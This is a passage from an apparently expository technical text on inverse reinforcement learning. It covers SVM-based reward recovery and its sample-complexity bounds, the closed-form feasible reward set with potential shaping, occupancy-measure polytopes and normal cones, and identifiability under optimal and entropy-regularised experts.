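subject to F_ai · R ≥ 1 for every state i and every action a that the expert does not take there.

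The 1 on the right-hand side is an arbitrary choice of scale. If F_ai · R is positive for every point, scaling R can make the smallest of these values equal to 1. A constant reward never satisfies the constraints, because it makes F_ai · R zero for every point. If the origin is inside the convex hull or on its boundary, no reward satisfies the constraints.

Minimizing the L1 norm of R is equivalent to maximizing the margin. If R meets the constraints and has L1 norm N, then R/N has norm 1 and a margin of at least 1/N. The smallest norm that meets the constraints is therefore 1/β, where β is the largest margin that a reward of norm 1 can have.

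In the two-state example, the only constraint is R(2) − R(1) ≥ 1. Every reward of the form (−t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1 meets it exactly and has the minimum norm, t + (1 − t) = 1. The rewards (0, 1), (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0), which differ only by a constant, are therefore all solutions, and different solvers may return different ones.

Like Ng and Russell's linear program, the support vector machine favours a small L1 norm, but it treats the gaps between the expert's action and the others differently. The linear program maximises a sum of gaps, so the gap can be zero in one state if that allows a larger gap elsewhere. The support vector machine requires a positive gap in every state, which protects each inequality against estimation error.

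### Why an error of half the margin does no harm

Suppose the observer computes estimates F̂_ai from data, and let ε be the largest error in any entry. Let R̂ be the reward that the support vector machine returns for these estimates. If ε is at most β/2, then R̂ makes the expert's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities.

The proof uses the fact that if no entry of a list x is larger than ε in absolute value, then |x · R| ≤ ε‖R‖₁. This is why the L1 norm is convenient to minimise.

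1. **The true problem has a good reward.** By strict separability there is a reward R* with norm 1 and F_ai · R* ≥ β. Replacing F_ai with F̂_ai changes this number by at most ε, so F̂_ai · R* ≥ β − ε.
2. **A multiple of that reward meets the estimated constraints.** Dividing R* by β − ε gives a reward whose product with every F̂_ai is at least 1, and whose norm is 1/(β − ε).
3. **The program's answer is no larger.** R̂ has the smallest norm among all rewards that meet the estimated constraints, so ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε).
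4. **Return to the true problem.** Replacing F̂_ai with F_ai again costs at most ε‖R̂‖₁, so

F_ai · R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε) = (β − 2ε)/(β − ε).

The last expression is nonnegative when ε ≤ β/2. When ε < β/2, it is positive, so the expert's policy is the only optimal one for R̂. The factor of two appears because the error enters in both step 1 and step 4.

Komanduru and Honorio prove a slightly more general result. For any c between 0 and 1, F_ai · R̂ is at least c if ε ≤ β(1 − c)/(2 − c). For c = 1/2, an error of at most β/3 is enough. Only an error of zero guarantees a value of at least 1, the gap that the program imposed on the estimates.

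The guarantee can be conservative. In the two-state example β is 1, so the theorem allows errors of up to 0.5. The entries of each estimate must also sum to zero, so each estimate has the form (−x, x). The program returns a valid reward whenever x is positive, which is true for any error below 1.

### How many samples are enough

It remains to work out how much data keeps the error in F below β/2. Theorem 5.2 gives a sufficient number of samples m for each estimated transition matrix:

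m ≥ (64 / (αβ²)) · [((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ).

Here δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and d is the largest number of states that can follow any single state and action. The number α describes how easily the observer can collect data. Every state must be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. The conference version of the paper uses d where the preprint uses n, the number of states.

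The formula comes from three steps. First, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on estimating distributions from samples, leads to the result that 4 log(4nk/δ)/(αη²) samples are enough to bring the error in every transition probability below η, with probability at least 1 − δ. Second, carrying this error through the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + … bounds the error in F by 2η((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)². Third, setting this bound equal to β/2, solving for η and substituting the result into the sample count gives the formula, with 64 coming from 4 × 16.

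The table uses one of the settings from Komanduru and Honorio's experiments, with five states, five actions, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0032. It uses δ = 0.05, so the reward is valid with probability at least 95 percent. Any state can follow any other, so d = 5.

| Part of the formula | Value |
|---|---|
| 64/β² | 6,250,000 |
| [((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² = (1.4/0.81)² | 2.99 |
| log(4nk/δ) = log 2,000 | 7.60 |
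| Product | 1.4 × 10⁸ |

The bound is therefore about 1.4 × 10⁸ divided by α. The probabilities of reaching the five states from the starting state sum to 1, so α is at most 1/5, and m is at least 7 × 10⁸. This is a lot of data for an environment with only 125 transition probabilities.

Most of this number comes from the margin β, since halving β quadruples the bound. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the same β, the second factor would grow from about 3 to about 212,000, and the bound would grow to about 10¹³/α.

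The samples here are observations of the environment. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly, so it does not show how many demonstrations are needed. Recordings of the expert are not enough to estimate F_ai, which depends on what happens after actions the expert never takes. An expert that always goes to state 2, for example, provides no data on what "go to 1" does. Komanduru and Honorio generated their data by choosing actions at random.

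### When there is no margin

If the origin is on the boundary of the convex hull, no amount of data is guaranteed to be enough. The bound grows without limit as β approaches zero, and the three-state example shows why.

Suppose every move in that environment sometimes slips and takes the agent to a random state, with the same probabilities for every move. The rewards that fit are still those with R(1) = R(2) ≥ R(3), and the origin is still on an edge of the hull, between two points in exactly opposite directions from it. If an observer estimates the probabilities separately for each state and action, the estimated slip rates will differ slightly by chance. The estimated points will then not be exactly opposite, and the origin will fall just inside or just outside the hull.

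If the origin falls inside, only constant rewards fit the estimates and the support vector machine has no solution. If it falls outside, the program returns a reward, but R(1) and R(2) generally differ slightly, so the expert's policy is not optimal for that reward. More data makes the errors smaller, but even a tiny error moves the origin off the edge. This problem does not arise in an environment without randomness, because a single observation of each action in each state gives the exact transitions.

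The case where the origin is inside the hull is more stable, because with enough data the estimated points also surround the origin, and the observer can correctly conclude that only constant rewards fit.

An observer usually doesn't know β in advance. Komanduru and Honorio therefore also give a check that the observer can make after solving the program. First, compute the error ε that the sample size allows:

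ε = 2 · √(4 log(4nk/δ)/(αm)) · ((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)².

By step 4 of the proof, F_ai · R̂ ≥ 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁, so if ‖R̂‖₁ is below 1/ε, the returned reward R̂ is valid with probability at least 1 − δ. Komanduru and Honorio ask for a norm much smaller than 1/ε, but by this inequality any norm below 1/ε is enough.

In the same five-state setting, with α = 0.2 and a million samples, ε is about 0.043 and 1/ε is about 23, so a reward with norm 10 passes the check. If β is 0.0032, however, the reward has a norm of around 1/0.0032, or about 300, and the observer needs more data. A large norm therefore indicates that the problem is close to the boundary.

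### The experiments

Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on randomly generated environments, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven states and seven actions. The discount factor was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. In most tests, each action led to a few states with high probability and to the rest with low probability, much like the noisy moves in Ng and Russell's grid.

For each environment they simulated trajectories with random actions, estimated the transition probabilities, and gave the same estimates to the support vector machine and to Ng and Russell's linear program. They then recorded how often the returned rewards satisfied the true inequalities for different numbers of samples.

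The support vector machine succeeded in almost all of the environments once the number of samples reached the order that the theorem prescribes, while the linear program succeeded in far fewer. The preprint by Komanduru and Honorio also includes 20 environments with ten states and ten actions. For the seven-state environments, the conference version adds a multiplicative-weights algorithm for imitating an expert, Bayesian IRL and Gaussian process IRL, all of which also succeeded in far fewer environments than the support vector machine.

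This comparison has several limits. Komanduru and Honorio checked that every environment had a positive margin, so the tests did not include the cases that the support vector machine cannot solve. The rival methods were also designed for different purposes. Gaussian process IRL, for example, assumes a different model of the expert, under which the returned reward need not make the observed policy optimal in the usual sense. With γ = 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only 1 percent of its value, so these experts hardly plan ahead. One referee asked for larger and more realistic tasks, such as grid worlds or video games.

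The success criterion is also weak, because F_ai · R̂ ≥ 0 holds for every constant reward. A program that returned a reward of 1 in every state would have succeeded in every environment without using any data. The support vector machine's constraints exclude constant rewards, but the linear program returns zero, and so succeeds trivially, if its penalty weight λ is large enough. Komanduru and Honorio do not report which λ they used. The results still show that the linear program's non-trivial rewards are fragile under estimation error, but requiring a strict inequality would have been a better test.

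### How few samples could be enough

Theorem 5.2 gives a number of samples that is enough for one method. The 2021 paper by Komanduru and Honorio seeks a number that is too small for every method. It builds a collection of problems whose data look almost the same but whose valid rewards differ. An observer who could reliably find a valid reward could also tell the problems apart, and information theory sets a minimum number of samples for doing that.

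Every problem in the collection has n states and two actions, and the expert always takes the first. From any state, this action leads to each of the n states with probability 1/n. The second action's probabilities vary slightly between problems and between states, but always stay within a small distance ρ of 1/n. F_ai is then the difference between the two actions' rows of probabilities, because the expert's next state has the same distribution from every state. Komanduru and Honorio can therefore place the points F_ai anywhere within a small ball by choosing the second action's probabilities.

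The points that define the rewards come from a *spherical code*, a set of points on a sphere in which any two are at least a given angle apart. With n states, the construction takes place in n − 1 dimensions, so four states give the ordinary sphere, where the 12 corners of a regular icosahedron are an example. Joining neighbouring corners gives a solid with 20 triangular faces. The rays from the origin through each face form a cone, and these cones overlap only along their sides. Each face defines one problem, in which the valid rewards are exactly those in the face's cone, up to an added constant.

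A reward strictly inside one cone is not valid for any other problem, so an observer who finds a reward that makes the expert's policy uniquely optimal has identified the problem. Constant rewards are valid for every problem, so the bound does not apply to a method that is allowed to return one, but Komanduru and Honorio state their aim as finding a reward that uniquely generates the expert's policy.

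**The limit.** Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on the chance of error when someone has to guess which of N equally likely possibilities produced some data:

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log N.

The quantity I is the information the data carry about the right answer. Because all the problems have nearly the same probabilities, each recorded transition adds at most 2ρ²n/(1 − nρ) to I. With too few transitions, I is much smaller than log N and the error is likely.

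A margin of β requires ρ to be at least β√(n − 2). At this minimum distance, the spherical code has n points, its solid has n faces, and the collection contains n problems. A code with more points would give more problems, but for the same margin it would also need a larger ρ, which makes the problems easier to tell apart. Komanduru and Honorio use the collection of n problems for both their final results.

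The first result takes ρ = 1/√(2n(n − 1)). Any method then fails at least half of the time if the number of samples is at most

(n − 1)(½ log n − log 2)(1 − √(n/(2(n − 1)))) + 1.

For large n this is of order n log n, with small constants. The formula gives about 47 samples for 100 states and about 800 for 1,000 states. With four states or fewer, ½ log n is at most log 2, so the bound excludes nothing.

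The second result lets β be smaller. Any method then fails at least half of the time if the number of samples is at most

(½ log n − log 2)(1 − nβ√(n − 2))/(2n(n − 2)β²) + 1,

which is of order log n/(n²β²) when β is small. Both this bound and Theorem 5.2 are proportional to 1/β², so the effect of the margin on the amount of data is not an artefact of the support vector machine.

For the same margin β, the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples differ by a factor of about n⁴, before counting the factor 1/α. The abstracts of the two papers give n² log(nk) samples as enough and n log n as necessary, a gap of only about n, because the first figure treats β as a constant. In the n log n result, β shrinks as n grows, since β² is 1/(2n(n − 1)(n − 2)). With that β, the 2019 paper's bound, of order n² log(nk)/β², becomes order n⁵ log(nk).

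For seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples. The upper bound for δ = 0.05 is 2.0 × 10⁸/α, which is at least 1.4 × 10⁹ because α cannot exceed 1/7.

Komanduru and Honorio compared the lower bound with simulations in this setting, using the support vector machine, the linear program and the three other methods from the conference paper. All five succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the bound, and improved only well above it. A second set of tests, with β of about 0.0056, showed the same pattern for the support vector machine and the linear program.

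These results are consistent with the bound but do not show that it is close to the true requirement. Seven states and seven actions make 49 combinations, so 370 random samples cover each one fewer than eight times on average, and estimates from so little data would be poor whether or not the bound is tight. Narrowing the gap would require either a set of problems that are harder to tell apart or a less pessimistic analysis of how errors in the probabilities affect F.

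## The whole set in closed form, from 2021

Ng and Russell's inequalities can be used to check whether a given reward fits the expert's policy, but they don't directly produce the rewards that fit. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) gave a formula that generates all of them, including rewards that depend on the action. To bound the effect of estimation errors on the recovered reward without assuming a particular algorithm, they studied the whole feasible reward set and treated an IRL algorithm as a function that picks one member of it.

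### A formula for every reward that fits

When the reward depends on the action, r(s, a) no longer cancels from the comparison between two actions, so the inequalities in the F_ai no longer apply. The underlying condition still holds. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when every action it takes has an advantage of zero and every other action has an advantage of zero or less. Metelli and colleagues showed that the rewards satisfying this condition are those of the form

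r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a).

Here V is any list of n numbers, one for each state. A(s, a) is zero if the expert ever takes action a in state s, and otherwise it can be any number that is at least zero. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose r fits. Let V be the expert's value function and let A be its advantage with the sign reversed. The definition of the Q-function gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and Q(s, a) = V(s) − A(s, a), which together give the formula.
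2. Suppose r has this form for some V and A. For the actions the expert takes, A is zero, so V satisfies the linear equations for the expert's value function. Those equations have only one solution, so V is the value function. The advantage of each action is then −A(s, a), which is never positive, so the policy is optimal.

A(s, a) is therefore the *shortfall* of an action, the amount the expert would lose by taking it once. The term containing V depends on the environment but not on the expert. The shortfall term doesn't depend on the environment, and the only thing about the expert that affects it is which actions the expert never takes. An expert that takes an action 1 percent of the time restricts the reward just as much as one that takes it 99 percent of the time.

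If the expert is deterministic and every action it doesn't take has a positive shortfall, its policy is the only optimal one. Metelli and colleagues state this for all experts, but it is false for an expert that randomises between actions, because a policy that always chose one of those actions would be equally good.

In the two-state environment, the rewards that fit an expert that always goes to state 2 are:

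- r(1, go to 1) = 0.1 V(1) − A(1)
- r(1, go to 2) = V(1) − 0.9 V(2)
- r(2, go to 1) = V(2) − 0.9 V(1) − A(2)
- r(2, go to 2) = 0.1 V(2)

V(1) and V(2) can be any numbers, and A(1) and A(2), the shortfalls of "go to 1" in the two states, must be at least zero. V = (9, 10) with a shortfall of 0.9 in both states gives the reward (0, 0, 1, 1), which is 1 for each step from state 2. V = (10, 10) with a shortfall of 1 in both states gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which is 1 for each move to state 2.

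Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same result for problems that end after H steps and have no discounting. The reward, the policy, V and A can now differ from step to step:

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a), with V_{H+1} = 0.

The 2021 paper prints a plus sign before the sum, but the definition of the Q-function requires a minus sign. The version here follows the restatement in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023). If the reward must be the same at every step, the feasible reward set shrinks to a slice of this larger set, as it does for state-only rewards.

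### Potential shaping

The terms containing V are called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell studied it in 1999 because designers often want to add hints to a reward, such as a bonus for approaching a goal, without changing which policy is best. They wrote the added term as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, so V is −Φ.

Shaping is harmless because its terms cancel along any path. An agent that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

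[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + … = V(s₀).

The total depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore raises the value of every policy in state s by the same amount, V(s), and leaves their ranking unchanged. Constant rewards are the special case in which V is the same in every state.

The rewards (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0.9, 0, 0.9) are equivalent, although the first gives 1 for being in state 2 and the second gives 0.9 for going there. The first minus the second is (0, −0.9, 1, 0.1), which is the shaping reward with V = (0, 1). Whatever the agent does, it earns exactly 1 more under the first reward if it starts in state 2, and the same under both if it starts in state 1, so observing its policy in this environment cannot show which of the two rewards it has.

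The shaping rewards also make up the whole lineality space of the feasible reward set. They all lie in it because adding one never affects whether a reward fits. Conversely, if r and −r both fit, no action has a positive advantage under either. Negating the reward negates every advantage, so all advantages are zero and r is a shaping reward.

### Counting dimensions

A reward in an environment with n states and k actions is a list of nk numbers. If the expert is deterministic, the formula has n free values V(s) and n(k − 1) free shortfalls, which also makes nk. Each reward comes from only one choice of V and A, because they are its value function and shortfalls. This gives the exact shape of the cone:

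- It has all nk dimensions.
- Its lineality space has n dimensions.
- It has n(k − 1) further edge directions, one for each action the expert doesn't take. Moving along an edge lowers the reward for that action and changes nothing else.

On the grid with 25 squares and four actions, the cone has 100 dimensions, a lineality space of 25 dimensions and 75 edge directions. The three inequalities for the goal square, which ruled out nothing when rewards depended only on the state, now restrict the reward too, because two actions with the same effect can have different rewards.

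Each additional action that the expert sometimes takes removes one edge direction and one dimension. If the expert takes every action in every state with positive probability, only the shaping rewards remain.

The 2019 classification by Komanduru and Honorio also becomes simpler when rewards can depend on actions. Every deterministic policy can then be uniquely optimal, whereas some, such as "alternate", never are under a state-only reward. A reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for all others gives every other action a shortfall of exactly 1.

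### Occupancy measures

The same cone has a second description, which starts from what policies do instead of what they earn. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The sum is over all steps t ≥ 0, and the probabilities depend on a starting distribution μ₀. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1. The expected discounted reward is r · d/(1 − γ), so a policy affects its return only through its occupancy measure.

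If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the four deterministic policies in the two-state environment have these occupancy measures:

| Policy | (1, go to 1) | (1, go to 2) | (2, go to 1) | (2, go to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always go to 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Alternate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the reward that is 1 in state 2, "always go to 2" has a return of 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, the average of its values from the two states, 9 and 10.

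A list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure exactly when it satisfies one flow equation for each state s:

Σ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

The left side sums d(s, a) over actions, giving the total time spent in s. The right side is the time due to starting in s plus the time due to arriving from elsewhere. Any solution determines a policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total for s.

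The flow equations and the inequalities d ≥ 0 are linear, so the occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides. The n equations reduce its dimension from nk to n(k − 1). If the agent can start in any state, the corners are the occupancy measures of the kⁿ deterministic policies, and an edge joins two corners when their policies differ in a single state. In the example, the polytope is a quadrilateral whose corners are the rows of the table.

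Milosevic and Scherf (2025) explain in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that maximising a reward over this polytope is a linear program. They also consider goals such as exploration, which are nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure. An agent with such a goal can still look like a reward maximiser. Where its objective is highest, no direction within the polytope increases it, so the objective's gradient at that point, read as a reward function, belongs to the feasible reward set.

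### The set as a normal cone

At a point of a convex set, the *normal cone* contains every linear objective that the point maximises over the set. At a corner of a square table, for example, it contains all the directions in which no other part of the table extends further. A reward is a linear objective on the occupancy polytope, so the feasible reward set is the normal cone at the expert's occupancy measure d_E:

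{r : r · d_E ≥ r · d for every occupancy measure d}.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses linear-programming duality to show that this cone has an explicit description. The argument can be written in four steps:

1. **Find an upper bound.** Take any reward r and any list v such that v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ r(s, a) for every state and action. Multiply each inequality by d(s, a) and add them up. The flow equations simplify the left side to (1 − γ)μ₀ · v, so r · d ≤ (1 − γ)μ₀ · v for every occupancy measure d.
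2. **Tighten the bound.** By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest such bound equals the largest r · d. The optimal value function is a list v that attains it.
3. **Test the expert.** The expert is therefore optimal exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities and gives a bound equal to r · d_E.
4. **Read off the shortfalls.** Let A(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − r(s, a), which is never negative. The gap between the bound and r · d_E is Σ d_E(s, a) A(s, a). It is zero exactly when A is zero for every state-action pair that the expert visits.

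Rearranging the definition of A gives the 2021 formula, with the added condition that A is zero on the pairs the expert visits. The paper works with rewards that are nonnegative and sum to 1, so its feasible reward set is a bounded slice of the cone. Adding a constant to any reward and rescaling it gives a reward in this slice with the same optimal policies, so the restriction excludes no behaviour.

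The normal cone can gain directions when the expert must obey additional rules. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes each reward in the cone as a shaping reward plus a nonnegative combination of directions, one for each inequality that holds with equality at the expert's occupancy measure. Without additional rules, those inequalities are d(s, a) ≥ 0 for pairs the expert never visits, and their directions are the edges described above. Suppose a rule in the two-state environment lets an agent spend at most half of its discounted time in state 2, and the expert reaches the limit. The reward (0, 0, 1, 1) is then another direction, and any positive amount of it can be added to a reward that fits, because the rule prevents the expert from spending more time in state 2.

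### The fan

Every reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy, so the cones of the deterministic policies cover the whole space of rewards. They overlap only on their boundaries, because a reward strictly inside one cone gives every other action a positive shortfall, so that cone's policy is the only optimal one. This collection of cones is called the *normal fan* of the polytope.

The fan for the two-state environment lies in four dimensions, but all the cones share the same two-dimensional lineality space, so a flat picture is enough. Start with any reward and subtract the shaping reward whose V is the value function of "always go to 2". The two rewards for going to state 2 become zero. The other two become the advantages of going to state 1 once, from state 1 and from state 2, for an agent that otherwise always goes to 2:

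- x = r(1, go to 1) − 0.1 r(1, go to 2) − 0.9 r(2, go to 2)
- y = r(2, go to 1) + 0.9 r(1, go to 2) − 1.9 r(2, go to 2)

Each reward now maps to a point (x, y) in a plane, and two rewards map to the same point exactly when they differ by shaping. Each policy's cone is a wedge with its tip at the origin. The last column of the table gives the probability that a reward falls in the wedge if the reward's four entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

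| Policy | Wedge | Share of random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to 2 | x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0 | 34% |
| Stay put | x ≥ 0 and y ≤ −9x | 2% |
| Always go to 1 | x ≥ 0 and −9x ≤ y ≤ 19x/9 | 34% |
| Alternate | y ≥ 0 and y ≥ 19x/9 | 30% |

All four wedges have positive area, so all four cones are full-dimensional. The "stay put" wedge is narrow because an agent takes the loss from moving once but benefits from a better state forever. If staying in state 2 gives more reward per step than staying in state 1, the agent remains in state 1 only if the reward for moving is lower than the reward for staying in state 1 by at least nine times that difference.

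Each corner of the four-sided polytope corresponds to a wedge of the fan, and each side corresponds to the line between two neighbouring wedges, where two policies tie. The whole polytope corresponds to the origin, where the reward is pure shaping and every policy is optimal. For example, an expert that always goes from 1 to 2 but randomises in state 2 has an occupancy measure on the side between "always go to 2" and "alternate". The rewards that fit this expert form a three-dimensional cone with x ≤ 0 and y = 0.

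*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) uses the fan to study agents whose losses change over time. The loss can change by any amount without affecting the optimal policy if it stays inside one cone, but even a small change can reverse the policy if it crosses a boundary. The same applies to an expert whose reward drifts. If the reward changed from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 100, 0, 100), the expert's behaviour would not change, but a change from (0, 0.01, 0, 0.01) to (0.01, 0, 0.01, 0) would make the expert go to state 1 instead of state 2.

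### Returning to state-only rewards

A state-only reward in the two-state environment has the form (R(1), R(1), R(2), R(2)). Substituting this into the formulas gives x = y = 0.9(R(1) − R(2)), so all state-only rewards lie on the line y = x.

This line runs through the interior of two wedges. When R(2) is larger than R(1), x and y are negative and "always go to 2" is optimal. When R(1) is larger, "always go to 1" is optimal. The line touches the wedges for "stay put" and "alternate" only at the origin, where R(1) = R(2), so constant rewards are the only state-only rewards that fit either of these two policies.

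The earlier results for "alternate" thus followed from the restriction to state-only rewards. If rewards can depend on the action, a reward of 1 for each switch between states explains that policy. The restriction also removes most of the shaping, since V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) must be the same for every action in a state. In this environment that requires V(1) = V(2), so shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

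Assuming state-only rewards leaves fewer rewards to choose from, so observers have a reason to do it when they can defend the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, however, the remaining rewards may not include the expert's real reward or any equivalent reward.

### States the expert never visits

The two descriptions of the feasible reward set can differ if the expert never reaches some states. Metelli and colleagues (2021, 2023) require the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, and Lindner and colleagues require this at every step as well. Under the normal cone description, the expert only needs to have the highest expected return from the starting distribution, so its actions in states it never reaches do not matter. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) adopt this second definition in *Reward Compatibility* and describe the earlier ones as more restrictive.

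Suppose the agent in the two-state environment always starts in state 1 and the expert's policy is "stay put", so the expert never visits state 2. Under the first definition, the feasible rewards are the narrow wedge for "stay put", which contains 2 percent of random rewards. Under the second, "stay put" and "always go to 1" have the same occupancy measure, (1, 0, 0, 0), so the polytope has only three corners. The feasible set is then the union of the two policies' wedges, given by x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 19x/9, which contains 36 percent of random rewards.

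The reward (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives 1 for each step taken from state 1, is in the second set but not the first. The expert's policy is optimal from its starting state, but if the expert were placed in state 2, it would stay there and receive no reward.

In general, the second definition accepts a reward if the expert's policy can be made optimal everywhere by changing its actions only in states it never reaches. The explicit formula still works, but the shortfall can be positive for every action in an unvisited state, including the one in the expert's policy. V can then exceed the optimal value in that state, as long as no shortfall in any state is negative. For the reward (1, 1, 0, 0), V(2) can be any number from 9, the optimal value, to 10.

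The second set is always convex because it is a normal cone. But the rewards that fit need not form a convex set for the shopper whose choice between the bakery and the butcher nobody sees. She does reach the street and choose a shop, so her unseen choice affects her return.

The two definitions agree if the expert visits every state with positive probability. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states the explicit form under this condition. The condition is harder to satisfy in problems with a fixed number of steps, because the expert must have some chance of being in every state at every step. An agent that always starts in the corner of a 25-square grid cannot be in any of the other 24 squares at step 1.

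Both definitions are valid, and the data usually determine which one is useful. Metelli and colleagues let the observer ask the expert what it would do in any state, so the observer knows the whole policy and can use the first definition. An observer with only recordings doesn't know what the expert would do in unvisited states, so it has to use the second.

### Continuous states and actions

A robot arm has infinitely many positions and can apply infinitely many forces, so its reward is not a finite list of numbers. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, extended the linear-programming argument to this case. They assume that the states and actions form closed, bounded regions, and that there is a limit on how fast costs and transition probabilities change (a Lipschitz condition).

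The 2021 paper uses costs, which the expert minimises, so the signs are reversed. A cost function c fits the expert exactly when some function u of the state, also with a limited rate of change, meets two conditions. The difference c(s, a) − [u(s) − γE(u(s′) | s, a)] must be at least zero for every state and action, and its average over the expert's occupancy measure must be zero. This difference is the shortfall again, and the part in square brackets is the shaping term.

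Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the feasible costs form a closed convex cone. The cone contains all constant costs, and any cost in it stays in it after shaping. The expert can follow any policy, including one whose actions depend on the whole history.

They also relax the two conditions, letting the difference fall to −ε and its expected discounted total over the expert's visits rise to ε. The costs that meet the relaxed conditions are exactly those under which the expert's total cost is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the minimum, which is 11ε when γ = 0.9.

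According to Kamoutsi and colleagues, their set reduces to the one in the earlier papers when there are finitely many states and actions. This is true if the expert visits every state. Otherwise their set can be larger, because their definition measures optimality from the starting distribution. With infinitely many states and actions, the cone generally has no finite list of edges, and a computer can only approximate it.

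## What a single policy identifies: results of 2021 and 2022 and their extensions

Metelli and colleagues' 2021 formula generates every reward that fits a policy, so an observer can work out what those rewards have in common. A *feature* of a reward is any quantity one can calculate from it, such as the reward for one action, the return of some policy, or the difference between two returns. A policy *identifies* a feature if the feature has the same value for every reward in the feasible reward set.

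### An optimal expert fixes signs but not sizes

The simplest features are the linear ones, which are weighted sums w · r of the entries of the reward. A deterministic optimal expert identifies none of them except the trivial one, whose weights are all zero. The cone has all nk dimensions, so a reward strictly inside it can be moved a short way in the direction w without leaving the cone. If w is not zero, this changes w · r, so the expert's policy does not determine its value.

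When an expert randomises between actions, its policy identifies slightly more about the reward. Those actions must have equal returns, but the sizes of all other differences in return remain unknown.

A single policy does constrain the signs of some linear features of the reward. Suppose the agent can start in any state. By the normal-cone description, every reward r in the set satisfies r · d_E − r · d ≥ 0 for every occupancy measure d, so no other policy earns more than the expert's. By the duality of cones, every linear feature that is never negative on the set is a non-negative multiple of r · d_E − r · d for some occupancy measure d.

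These signs sometimes determine how two policies compare even when the expert follows neither. Suppose the expert in the two-state environment always goes to state 2. The observer can conclude that "stay put" does at least as well as "always go to 1", because the two policies behave identically from state 1, and from state 2 "stay put" does exactly what the expert does.

The expert's policy does not determine whether "alternate" is better than "always go to 1", because rewards that fit the expert can rank the two differently. A reward of −1 for staying in state 1, and 0 otherwise, favours "alternate", while a reward of −1 for leaving state 2, and 0 otherwise, favours "always go to 1". Both rewards fit the expert.

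### An expert with a taste for randomness

The entropy-regularised expert receives a bonus for randomness of −λ log π(a | s) each time it takes action a in state s, so rarer actions bring a larger bonus. The average bonus in a state is λ times the *entropy* of the policy there. With two actions, this average is 0.69λ if the expert chooses them equally often, 0.33λ if it chooses one of them nine times out of ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

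Let V and Q be the expert's value function and Q-function with future bonuses included. Cao and colleagues start from the known form of the best policy:

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), where V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), with the sum running over all actions.

Unlike an ordinary optimal expert's choices, these probabilities change with every change in Q − V. An observer who knows λ can therefore take logarithms and recover Q(s, a) − V(s) = λ log π(a | s) for every action. Substituting Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) gives

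r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

with v = V. Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper adds the converse. Take any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any list v of n numbers. The reward defined by this formula has v as its value function and π as its best policy. The proof shows that no other value function is possible:

1. Let V be the true value function of this reward, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Putting the reward into the equation for V gives exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)).
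2. The right-hand side is a weighted average of numbers that are at most exp(γ g_max), where g_max is the largest value of g. In the state where g is largest, this means g_max ≤ γ g_max, so g_max ≤ 0.
3. The same argument in the state where g is smallest gives g_min ≥ 0.
4. So g is zero everywhere, V = v, and the formula for the best policy returns π.

The feasible reward set is now a flat space of dimension n that usually does not pass through the origin. Cao and colleagues confirm the dimension by counting. A reward has nk entries, and the policy has n(k − 1) independent entries because its probabilities in each state sum to 1. The difference, nk − n(k − 1) = n, is the dimension of the set.

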